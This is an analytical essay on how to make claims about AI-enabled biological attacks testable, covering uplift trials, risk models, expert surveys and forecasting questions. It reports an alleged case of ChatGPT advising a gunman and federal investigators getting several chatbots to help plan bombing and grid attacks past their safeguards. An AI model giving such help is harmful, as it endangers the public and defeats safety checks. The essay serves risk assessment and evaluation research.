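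Conventional attacks give a rough idea of how long misuse takes to appear. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026) reports that a gunman killed two people in Florida in April 2025, allegedly after asking ChatGPT for advice, and that the state's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI a year later. The AI Incident Database's *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) lists another alleged case, a bombing in California. If it can take more than two years for a case involving ordinary weapons to occur, and another year for officials to announce an investigation into the chatbot's role, a biological project could easily take longer. But anyone who uses this delay to explain the absence of an AI-enabled biological attack should say how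 long they expect the delay to last.

Some attacks may also have escaped notice. Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to spread biological agents before its 1995 subway attack, and the authorities learned of these attempts only afterward. Governments may also keep plots secret to protect an investigation. In October 2026, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, according to Digital Journal's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). Because he described a possibility, his warning is slight evidence that MI5 had not seen such an attack, but he might have spoken the same way about a case he could not reveal.

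The absence of known attacks is weaker evidence if some attacks stay hidden. Suppose the public would learn of only half of all AI-enabled attacks. A claim that the chance of an attack is 50% a year then implies a 25% chance of a publicly known one, and the chance of three years without a known attack rises from 12.5% to 42%. Three such years would count much less against the claim. But assuming that half stay hidden is generous if the claim is about mass casualties, because thousands of deaths are hard to overlook. Investigators might still mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one or never learn that the attacker used AI.

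### When "the safeguards worked" becomes an excuse

AI companies could also explain the absence of attacks by saying that their safeguards prevented them. When a precaution works, nothing happens, and people may conclude that they never needed it. This is often called the prevention paradox, although epidemiologists also use that name for a different problem.

Safeguards may explain the absence of attacks, but the absence alone can't support that explanation. Suppose unprotected models would create a 1.5% yearly chance of an attack, and safeguards cut it to 0.3%. Three years without an attack would then be 99.1% likely. They would be just as likely if the yearly chance had been 0.3% all along and the safeguards did nothing. The likelihood ratio between these two possibilities is 1, no matter how many years pass without an attack.

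The claim that safeguards have prevented an attack can't be refuted if its defenders treat a year without an attack as proof that the safeguards work, and an attack as proof only that they should have been stronger. The dates already rule out the simplest version of the claim. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their stronger biological protections in mid-2025, so those protections can't explain the absence of attacks in 2023 and 2024. A defender can plausibly reply that earlier models were too weak to be dangerous, but that would mean the models' weakness, rather than the safeguards, explains those years.

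Researchers can test the explanation without waiting for an attack, starting with how hard it is to get past the safeguards. Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in planning a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. This is only indirect evidence about biology, where some companies use additional filters. But most of the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues also had little trouble with safeguards. If determined users can usually get past them, the absence of an attack is probably due more to a lack of motive or practical skill than to the safeguards.

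Open models provide a second test, because users can strip out their safeguards, as Gopal and colleagues showed with Llama 2. Anyone who thinks safeguards on closed models are holding attackers back should expect more plots, or more advanced ones, once open models have the same abilities. They could say how large an increase they expect and by when. If the increase didn't come, they would have to conclude that the safeguards were preventing less than they had thought.

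A third source of evidence is the people whom companies have stopped or reported. In June 2026, Brazilian police arrested a farmer after OpenAI alerted the FBI to his conversations with ChatGPT. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), based on BBC reporting, says police believed he planned to kill his son and had discussed attacks on schools and churches. They found four bottles of unidentified substances at his home, and an officer said the search had confirmed everything OpenAI reported. The farmer's lawyer said his client had only been talking nonsense. The farmer left custody without charge after 54 days, while the investigation continued.

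Nobody has shown that this case involved a toxin, and it remains unclear whether OpenAI prevented a murder. But the police could search a house and test what they found, which gives outsiders far more evidence than a company's statement that its filters work. Suppose a company announced that it had referred 20 users to the police over biological weapons in one year. The company would have good evidence that it had prevented something if the police found real preparations in five of those cases, but evidence mainly of alarming talk if they found none.

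### Plots and failures as earlier evidence

Failed attempts and disrupted plots are much more common than successful attacks, so they can reveal a change in the danger much sooner. The count that Alexe cites averages a little under one case a year for a single toxin. Suppose the normal rate is one a year, and someone claims that AI has tripled it. If cases occur independently, nine cases in three years would be about 49 times as likely under that claim as under the normal rate. Three cases would be about 15 times as likely under the normal rate. Either result would be far more informative than three years without a mass-casualty attack, which shifted the odds between an annual risk of 0.3% and one of 1.5% by only 4%.

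The count has to include every plot, whether or not a chatbot was involved. As chatbots replace search engines, more plotters will use them because more people in general do. If half of all adults used chatbots, about half of plotters probably would too, even if the models were useless to them. Police and reporters also now know to look for chat logs, so the number of cases "involving AI" could rise sharply while the danger stayed the same. One plot with no reported help from AI is the plan to poison children with sweets that the US Department of Justice described in November 2025, when the leader of a violent extremist group pleaded guilty.

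How far each plot got matters as well as how many there were. Most of the toxin plots on record produced only crude material. If police began seizing much better material from people with no more training than earlier plotters, it would be a serious warning sign even if nobody had been hurt. Investigators would then need to determine whether AI was the reason, by checking what the plotters asked the model, what answers they got and whether they could have found the same information with a search engine. In the Indian case, a trial might reveal the doctor's conversations with the chatbot and show whether it gave him anything his searches had not.

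If plots stayed as rare and crude as before for several years after capable models became widely available without safeguards, that would also support the sceptics' doubt that AI greatly helps the kinds of people who attempt them. It would be weaker evidence about state programmes, which governments can hide for decades and the police rarely disrupt.

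## Stating a claim by actor, agent class, scale and date

Counting plots can test a warning only if the person who issued it has said how many plots to expect, from whom and by when, which few people do. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complained that people mostly describe the gravest AI risks in "comparatively vague" terms, and proposed breaking each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous abilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. This breakdown organizes the risk, but Ruth and Omar, who read the same sentence about AI and weapons so differently, could both accept it.

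### The parts of a complete claim

A claim needs eight parts before two people can agree on what it predicts.

| Part | What to state | Common wording that leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Training, money, team size and any state backing | "bad actors" |
| Agent class | For example, transmissible viruses or non-transmissible toxins | "biological weapons" |
| Casualties | A range of deaths or serious injuries from one attack | "catastrophic" |
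| Period | A start date and an end date | "soon" |
| Baseline | The tools the actor would otherwise have | "help" |
| Access | Which models, who can use them, and whether safeguards are on | "AI" |
| Probability | A number or a range | "could" |
| Contrary observation | A result that would count against the claim, and when someone could look for it | Usually nothing |

The actor needs the most care. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, complained that work on AI safety is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model", so that states and organised terrorist groups get too little attention. They also said that tests involving viruses are a poor guide to non-transmissible agents, because the technical steps are different. If they are right, a company that shows its model is useless to a loner trying to make a virus has shown very little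 about a state laboratory making a toxin. Readers would not notice this gap if the company said only that its model "does not help people make biological weapons".

Hersman and Nelson made a similar mistake themselves. They wrote that AI can help people get round export controls and hide their activities, "allowing anyone to circumvent international guardrails without detection". This doesn't specify the actor, since "anyone" could be a teenager or a government.

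Even the term "lone attacker" is too loose. Righetti uses "lone wolf" for groups of up to five people, some with doctorates, who have budgets of $10,000 to $1 million. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) imagined one person with $7,500. Five scientists with $1 million could attempt things that this person could not, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

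Access can matter as much as ability. In a model of cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues estimated that one AI system would add about $68 billion a year in damage if anyone could use it online, but only $0.3 billion if the developer limited access to vetted users. They assumed publishing the weights would double the larger figure. These estimates are rough, but a warning that doesn't specify who can use a system could misstate the damage by a factor of hundreds.

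The contrary observation should be something that people can look for without waiting for an attack, such as the result of a trial.

### Six steps from a scenario to expected harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure for filling in most of these parts. They developed it for cyberattacks and believe that it would also work for biological weapons. It has six steps:

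1. Choose scenarios, each with a particular actor, target and type of attack. Their cyber categories allowed 560 combinations, which they cut to a small set of plausible ones.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate all these figures for a world with little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, such as its scores on particular tests.
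5. Ask experts how each figure would change if a model could pass tests up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total yearly harm.

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt a fraud four times a year, succeed 10% of the time and steal $2 million with each success. The expected loss is 50 × 4 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $40 million a year. If an AI model brings in ten more groups, lets each group try five times a year and raises the success rate to 12%, the expected loss becomes $72 million. The total rises by 80%, although no single input rises by more than 25%.

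In step five, the experts write down their own estimates, discuss them and revise them privately. The revised estimates are then averaged. For each figure, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. A computer then draws a value at random from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible losses instead of one number. It could show, for example, a 10% chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year.

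Murray and colleagues prefer numbers partly because a prediction that uses a word like "significantly" is much harder to falsify. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage as before and yearly damage barely changes, something in the model is probably wrong. This check works for fraud and ransomware, which cause losses every year. It would hardly work for biological attacks, because they are so rare that they would still be rare if they became ten times as frequent.

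The team also tested its expert review by secretly altering three of the twelve probabilities it asked one cybersecurity specialist to review. He objected to all three, which shows that he was paying attention and could spot planted errors, but not that the other nine figures were right.

The whole procedure can take each expert up to a month of part-time work per scenario. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), had nine cybersecurity experts estimate AI's effect in only one scenario. To cover more scenarios, it experimented with language models that simulated experts, and one human checked their answers for implausible values.

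### Why the method got further with cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues used this procedure to look for a common minimum threshold for all AI companies. For cyberattacks, they had some evidence for each term in their formula for expected harm, attempts × chance of success × harm per success. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Researchers had also built a simulated company network where a model could attempt a full 32-step attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The earlier models in their comparison had never completed it.

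They therefore proposed that a company should add safeguards once its model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero on a fixed test with a fixed amount of computing. They used a confidence interval so that one lucky run would not trigger the rule. But the lower end of their interval is above zero whenever a model finishes even once, so one lucky run would still be enough. That may be acceptable, since a single success proves that the model can complete the task. Outsiders can still see what result would trigger the rule, and the rule does not depend on the dollar estimates.

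For biology, none of the three terms can be estimated from data. There have been almost no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. If someone overestimates the success rate of ransomware, records of real incidents will eventually expose the mistake, but a similar mistake about biological weapons could go unnoticed for decades.

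Biology also has no equivalent of the imitation network. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covered every stage, that models had not already mastered and that other groups had validated. Written tests mostly cover planning and troubleshooting. The judges in RAND's planning exercise rated whole plans instead of estimating the chance of success at each stage. Anthropic's uplift trials cover more of the process, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

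Anterola and colleagues described a threshold for possible later use. A company would add safeguards if the 90th percentile of the simulated results showed its model raising an attacker's chance of success by more than a ratio chosen in advance, such as two. The gain would have to come mainly from the practical stages, because models already do so well on written planning questions that further gains there mean little. Nobody has yet collected the expert estimates needed to apply this rule, and the paper gives no figures for attempts or casualties. The lack of these numbers does not mean that they would be low.

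### What counts as material help

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, studied the narrower question of whether a model helps non-experts write better attack plans. They defined "non-expert", "attack" and "helps" before collecting any data.

For biology, the team defined a non-expert as someone who had passed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics but had not completed a degree in biology or a related field. It excluded complete beginners because they probably could not act on a model's advice, and biology graduates because it thought they already knew enough to plan an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic would both count a biology graduate as someone with a basic technical background, so the results do not cover everyone their thresholds describe.

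The trial included 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, 139 of them in biology. The biological scenario specified a lone attacker, a non-transmissible agent, $7,500 and a goal of at least 100 serious infections. One group planned for a day with only a search engine and the internet. Another had the model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and used it to improve the same plan on the second. This let the researchers measure help with creating a plan separately from help with revising one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

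To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. The model gave no material help in biology. It gave material help in the radiological scenario, so Amazon added safeguards and tested again, and the model no longer exceeded the limits.

This is useful evidence that the model, which Amazon had not yet released, did not greatly improve the plans of people who knew very little biology, but not that it gave them no help. If it had raised a plan's estimated chance of causing mass casualties from 2% to 8%, the chance would have quadrupled, but a gain of 6 points on the 100-point scale would have been too small to count. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are only experts' opinions of what would have happened.

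The trial states nearly everything a complete claim needs, so someone who disagrees with the result can say whether they object to the participants, the baseline, the 100-casualty goal or the 10% rule.

### Turning a test result into a yearly risk

Righetti faced the same shortage of evidence as Anterola and colleagues but still published a number. Righetti's aim, unlike theirs, was to show policymakers how much a test result should worry them rather than to set a limit for companies to obey.

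Righetti's lone attackers act without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, and an epidemic means an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. Righetti then estimated six things:

- how many people have each level of training;
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory;
- what share would be stopped by practical problems or the police;
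- what share would try in a given year;
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic;
- how many people the epidemic would kill.

The estimates came from past attacks, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists. The starting figures include about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees and 200 million others. In the main AI scenario, an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates become able to make a virus, and graduates become twice as likely to try. A laboratory trial with a harmless substitute could test whether a model gives them the ability, but not whether they would use it.

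In that scenario, expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, compared with Righetti's 0.15% to 1%, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers had seen Righetti's figures and may have stayed close to them.

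The estimate has no date because it is conditional on AI reaching a particular level of capability. That is reasonable for studying consequences, but someone else would still have to predict when AI will reach that level. The estimate also excludes states, larger groups and non-transmissible agents, so Righetti treats it as closer to a minimum than a total for the biological risk from AI.

### A warning and a reassurance rewritten

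Hersman and Nelson wrote that "the barriers to engineering a pandemic have been lowered". In reply, the sceptical blogger almauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, challenged people who issue such warnings to name a terrorist group with these ambitions and asked, "what are the risk probabilities?" Both requests are fair, but almauroni gave no probabilities either, saying only that it is "still a long way" from having an idea to producing something that could cause mass casualties.

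Both statements could be true. To find out whether their authors really disagree, one could rewrite them as predictions about the same trial, with these terms:

- **Actor:** one person working alone for six months with $10,000, a science or engineering degree and no experience of laboratory biology.
- **Agent class and casualties:** transmissible viruses that could kill more than 10,000 people. Participants would do a harmless task that specialists had agreed beforehand was about as hard as the production stage.
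- **Period:** the trial reports its results by the end of 2028.
- **Baseline:** the internet, with AI tools blocked.
- **Access:** the best models that anyone can buy or download when the trial begins.

The probabilities in the next table are invented, and neither Hersman and Nelson nor almauroni has endorsed these versions.

| | Rewritten warning | Rewritten reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model raises the share who finish by at least 10 percentage points | The model raises the share who finish by less than 5 percentage points |
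| Probability | 70% | 80% |
| Result that would count against it | A gain below 10 points | A gain of 5 points or more |
| What it no longer covers | States, trained biologists, toxins, other stages, and whether anyone will attack | Trained biologists, toxins, other stages, and models released after the trial begins |

The 10-point threshold matches the gain among graduates in Righetti's scenario. A gain of 7 points would count against both predictions, because the sceptic expected a smaller gain and the people issuing the warning expected a larger one.

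With 300 people in each group and success rates of about 10% and 20%, the margin of error would be roughly 6 points. A result near either line could therefore be disputed, so both sides should agree before the trial to accept the measured gain. They would also have to accept that if nobody pays for the trial, neither prediction has passed a test.

The rewritten claim leaves out concerns on both sides. Hersman and Nelson were worried about states and about weapons other than viruses, and this trial would address neither. They would need another claim, perhaps about trained scientists and a harmless stand-in for a toxin. For almauroni, the biggest obstacles are obtaining an agent and spreading it, and a laboratory trial of production would test neither. Filters that would stop a real attacker might allow the harmless task, so the result would show how much a model can help someone but not how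 much help its safeguards would let through.

After a gain of 15 points, a sceptic could still hold the broader view by arguing that the difficulty of delivery would stop attackers anyway. That argument is legitimate, but everyone would know that the sceptic had been wrong on the narrower claim about production.

### Guesses that look like measurements

A critic could answer, with plenty of support, that this arithmetic only makes guesses look scientific. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reported that the field has no consensus on the best methods. Engineers who assess nuclear plants can usually list in advance the ways a plant might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI model that millions of people use for different things.

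The cyberattack figures show that such numbers can be unreliable even where data exist. Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion in yearly damage among ten kinds of attack by choosing values that added up to the right total. They also used two methods to estimate how often a model-assisted attack on a large organisation would succeed, and got 60% from one and about 8% from the other. They reported this conflict without resolving it, but a reader who saw only the final figure of $67.9 billion might mistake it for a measurement.

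In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, technical experts gave the biological plans written with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Experts on terrorist operations gave the same plans 19.6%. The researchers used the lower average, which was under the 4% limit they had set based on 89 past biological plots. The higher average was well over it. Forecasts about terrorism have long diverged like this. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions.

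People who avoid numbers are guessing too. When almauroni calls an attack a "remote chance", or Hersman and Nelson call other threats "more probable", they have some rough likelihood in mind, and readers have to guess what it is. Once the numbers are public, people can at least see where they disagree. Researchers can then investigate the gap between 2.6% and 19.6%. Perhaps the operations experts overlooked scientific errors that the technical experts noticed, or the technical experts were too strict about plans written in a few hours.

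The critic is right about how people should use such numbers. Anyone who publishes one should say which inputs come from data, which from expert judgment and which from assumption, and should give the whole range. Righetti was right to publish an estimate, because a range of 0.15% to 13% a year is enough for a government to conclude that the risk deserves attention. That range could not support a law that treated 0.9% and 1.1% differently, so Anterola and colleagues were right not to propose a numerical limit for biology.

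A prediction is also more useful when its author has to compare it with a result. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions before uplift trials on cyberattacks begin, and people could do the same in biology. The forecasts for Active Site's trial of novices were numbers, so it was clear afterwards that they were much too high. Someone who had predicted only "substantial help" could have pointed to the tasks on which the group with a model did better and claimed to be right.

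## Turning the risk into forecasting questions

A laboratory trial produces a numerical result on a known date, so anyone can check a forecast of it. Several groups have tried to write equally checkable questions about biological attacks and epidemics, where it is much harder to establish afterwards what happened and why.

### The 2025 expert survey

The largest study of expert opinion on the subject is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that researches prediction. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. More than three-quarters of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and hands-on laboratory work. Some of the experts came from workshops on AI and biosecurity,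 which probably attract people who already take the danger seriously.

Everyone estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then described 13 results that AI models might achieve by early 2026 and asked for a new estimate assuming each one. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. Some of the other results raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

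The experts also expected safeguards to lower the risk substantially. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus in a laboratory, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing the safeguards against answering dangerous questions, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Based on these medians, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This forecast assumes that the safeguards work as described, and it doesn't measure how well companies' existing safeguards work.

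The institute presented the study as one about bioweapons, but its question was about a "human-caused" epidemic, which could start with a laboratory accident and need not involve AI. The 0.3% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled attack. Righetti, whose own figure for lone attackers was 0.15%, thought accidents might explain part of the difference.

Medians also hide how little the forecasters agreed. The institute's summary gives margins of error for the medians, but these measure how precisely the survey estimated the middle opinion, not how widely opinions varied. For a follow-up survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about a similar event in 2028, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below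 0.005% and another quarter were at or above 1%, which is at least 200 times as high.

Righetti found the same thing in his survey of 11 reviewers. In several cases, the range that one reviewer considered 90% likely to contain the true figure did not overlap with another's. The uncertainty also grew with each step away from the laboratory, from about one order of magnitude for the number of people able to make a virus to two for the chance of an epidemic and three for the expected deaths.

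### The forecast that was years too late

Most participants in the 2025 study thought no AI model would match the top virology team until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched that team. The institute thought models had probably also met another of the 13 conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

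This should have had a large effect on the main forecast. Anyone who puts the overall risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if a model passes the test, must think the chance of a pass is at most 1 in 5, because a fifth of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once a model passes, that person should raise their estimate to 1.5%.

The follow-up survey took place after o3 had passed, and its median was still 0.3%. The two panels had different members and answered slightly different questions, so the results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. But they suggest that people react less to a surprising test score than they expect to. Once models were passing the test, people may have decided that it meant less than they had thought. That could be a sensible change of mind, but the 1.5% would then be a poor guide to what experts would believe when the condition came true. The institute could check this by asking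 the original 68 people the same question again.

### Rules for deciding the answer

Forecasters say that a question "resolves" when somebody rules on the answer, and the resolution criteria are the written rules for that ruling. "Will AI cause a biological attack?" has no usable rules. A better version might read: "Before 1 January 2031, will someone deliberately release a transmissible agent that causes more than 100,000 deaths, with material help from an AI model?" Even this needs at least six decisions:

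1. **Event.** Does a release count if the attacker meant to harm one person and started an epidemic by mistake?
2. **Deaths.** Are these confirmed deaths or excess deaths, and how long after the release do they count? Estimates for Covid-19 differ by millions, so an outbreak near the line could fall on either side of it.
3. **Intent.** Who decides that the release was deliberate, and how sure must they be?
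4. **AI's role.** What counts as material help, and compared with which other tools?
5. **Source.** Whose report settles the matter, and what happens if two sources disagree?
6. **Deadline.** Must the release happen by the date, or the deaths, or the official finding?

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) shows how easily such rules can go wrong. It covers a pandemic, or a comparable outbreak among animals or plants, before 1 January 2030. The cause must be an engineered organism, released accidentally or deliberately. The answer is Yes if at least two listed sources attribute the event to human activity, or if the person or laboratory responsible credibly admits it.

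These criteria are more carefully worded than most public warnings, but they fit the debate about AI badly. They exclude any organism that already exists in the same form outside laboratories, so the answer would still be No if a terrorist grew an unaltered natural pathogen with a chatbot's help at every stage and killed a million people. Yet an engineered crop disease that escaped by accident could make the answer Yes.

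People could also disagree about how to apply the rules on evidence. The organisers will rely on "broad scientific consensus" but also on declarations by two official bodies, which many scientists might reject. An admission is enough by itself if it is credible, a condition that matters because a terrorist group might claim responsibility for a natural outbreak. If an outbreak begins in late 2029, investigators may not agree on its origin for years. Righetti notes that a pandemic in 1977 probably came from a failed vaccine trial or a laboratory accident, but that much of the evidence on outbreaks of this kind remains in dispute. Because of such delays, a good question sets one deadline for the outbreak and a later one for deciding its origin.

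For anyone interested in AI, the largest gap in the criteria is that they don't mention it. Adding "with the help of AI" would not be enough, because an attacker's use of a chatbot proves little, and nobody can observe whether the attack would have failed without it. The available records may also be incomplete, since a court may seal some of them and an attacker who ran an open model on a private computer would leave no company logs.

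One way round this is to let the answer be a fraction. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute handled laboratory leaks in a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters. A panel of experts would examine each outbreak that killed at least 1,000 people and estimate the chance that it came from a laboratory. An estimate of 30% would count as 0.3 of an event. A panel could do the same for AI by estimating the chance that an attack would have failed with only the tools available in, say, 2021. Two attacks rated at 30% and 80% would count as 1.1 AI-enabled attacks. Forecasters would be predicting a panel's opinion, which is less satisfying than predicting a fact, but nobody would have to claim certainty about something unobservable.

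### What the open questions ask

Some forecasting questions do not involve attacks. One prediction-market question, *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation*, concerns people with a high-school education and runs to the end of 2029. It resolves Yes if, among other possibilities, the *International AI Safety Report* or the UK's AI institute explicitly states that AI "has materially lowered barriers" for non-experts.

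The 2026 edition of that report already says that AI systems can lower barriers of expertise. Whether "can lower" amounts to "has materially lowered" is a question about wording, so two traders who agree completely about AI could still bet against each other. The criteria also refer to "non-expert individuals", who could include physics graduates, although the title specifies people with a high-school education.

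The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reported a crowd forecast of 7% on its question around the start of 2026. On Metaculus' *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019), 160 forecasters put the chance at 25% in October 2025.

| Question | What would make the answer Yes | Must AI have helped? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute survey | A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people in 2028 | No | 0.3% |
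| RAND Forecasting Initiative | An engineered organism causes a major outbreak in people, animals or plants before 2030 | No | 7% |
| Metaculus | Synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030 | The title doesn't mention AI | 25% |
| Prediction market | For example, a listed body states that AI has materially lowered barriers for non-experts, by the end of 2029 | Yes, but no attack is needed | 70%, with very little trading |

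The Metaculus forecast comes to nearly 7% a year and the RAND forecast to nearly 2% when each is spread evenly over the time its question had left. Both are far above the survey's 0.3%, but the forecasters may not disagree, since 100 infections is a much lower threshold than 100,000 deaths. A speaker could quote the 25% to frighten an audience or the 0.3% to calm it, and would be citing a real forecast either way. None of the first three forecasts shows how much AI had added to the danger.

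### Why a quiet year hardly scores anyone

If 2028 passes without an epidemic of the kind in the survey, the 0.3% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.000009 and the 1.5% forecast a score of 0.000225. The difference is about 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast of 0% would get 0, the best possible score, even if the forecaster hadn't read the question.

If the epidemic happens, the scores will be about 0.994 and 0.970. That difference is about 110 times as large as in a year without an epidemic, but even if 1.5% is the right figure, an epidemic should happen only about once in 67 years. It would take around 1,600 yearly forecasts to show, at two standard errors, that the 1.5% forecaster was better.

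Using the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score would help only slightly. It depends on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so it heavily penalises people who call something nearly impossible and then see it occur. Even after an epidemic, the Brier score would barely separate a forecast of 0.005% from one of 0.3%. The logarithmic score would separate them widely, but only if an epidemic occurred. With the logarithmic score, telling 0.3% from 1.5% would take about 1,000 yearly forecasts instead of 1,600.

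Organisers could also pool many kinds of rare event, such as dam failures, large chemical leaks and coups in stable countries. With 160 unrelated events a year, they would have 1,600 forecasts in a decade. That would show who handles small probabilities well in general, but a person can do that without understanding biological weapons.

### Nearer questions

Questions about less extreme events give an answer much sooner. If one forecaster keeps saying 20% and another 60%, and the second is right, about 24 questions are enough to tell them apart. There are several possible substitutes, or proxies, for an attack:

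- **Test scores** arrive within weeks of a new model, but models soon reach the top of the scale.
- **Laboratory trials** are slower, but measure something closer to the danger.
- **Disrupted plots** are closest to real attacks. A question could ask how many people prosecutors in a list of countries will charge with making a biological agent in 2027. The answer would depend partly on how hard the police were looking.
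- **Companies' own labels** are easy to check. Metaculus has hosted a question on whether OpenAI would flag a high risk of this kind, but such a question forecasts a company's decision, not what a model can do.

Williams suggests other short-run questions, such as what share of DNA companies will voluntarily screen their customers and orders. The answer would provide some information about defences, which a test of an AI model cannot.

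The follow-up survey shows that a proxy can be used to check forecasters' judgment. Before Active Site reported the results of its trial of novices, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The median superforecaster predicted that 8% of the internet group and 16% of the group with a model would complete the core tasks. The median virologist predicted 30% and 40%, and the biosecurity experts were in between. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The groups were small enough that luck could explain some of this, but it is a reason not to assume that the people who know the laboratory best can best predict how a beginner will do in it.

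Forecasters erred in opposite directions in the two surveys, so no simple correction would fix both sets of forecasts. They expected AI to need at least five years longer than it did on the virology test, but expected far more from it in the laboratory trial than it delivered. Assuming from the first error that experts underestimate AI would have made the second error worse.

### Does skill at the proxy carry over?

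A proxy is useful for judging forecasts of an attack only if people who forecast the proxy well also forecast attacks well. Nobody can test this directly without attacks to score. Parry and colleagues instead took the 15 people who had been most accurate on 12 questions about the trial and looked at their forecasts of an outbreak. Their median was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to about 0.7%, a more than 70-fold range. The best forecasters of the trial were slightly less worried than the rest but disagreed with each other almost as much, so a government that asked only them would not get a much clearer answer.

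Learning the trial's result changed some participants' forecasts, though not by much. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers to questions about future trials also narrowed considerably, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. But the participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have changed their answers simply to match the group.

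Conditional questions are meant to connect the proxy to the danger. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how they would estimate the outbreak risk if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the group with a model succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. A fivefold increase in the success rate, from 5% to 25%, therefore only about doubled the estimated risk, presumably because other barriers would remain and because the total includes accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots.

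Such answers make it harder to change later what counts as evidence. The participants also predicted the results of repeating the study. After learning what happened in 2025, the median participant expected 7% of novices with a model to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If a repeat found 25%, the forecast would clearly have been too low, and anyone could check whether the participants then raised their estimate of the risk as they had said they would.

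Such questions have two limits. First, a trial can check the 7% but not the 0.7%, which is still a probability of something that may never happen. Second, a conditional forecast does not isolate a cause. If half of all novices succeeded in 2026, AI would probably also have become much better at planning, design and other tasks, and a forecaster who answers 1.3% may be taking those improvements into account. Forecasts about safeguards have the same problem. A country might pass a screening law because it had just had a narrow escape, so the law could be associated with a higher risk even if it worked.

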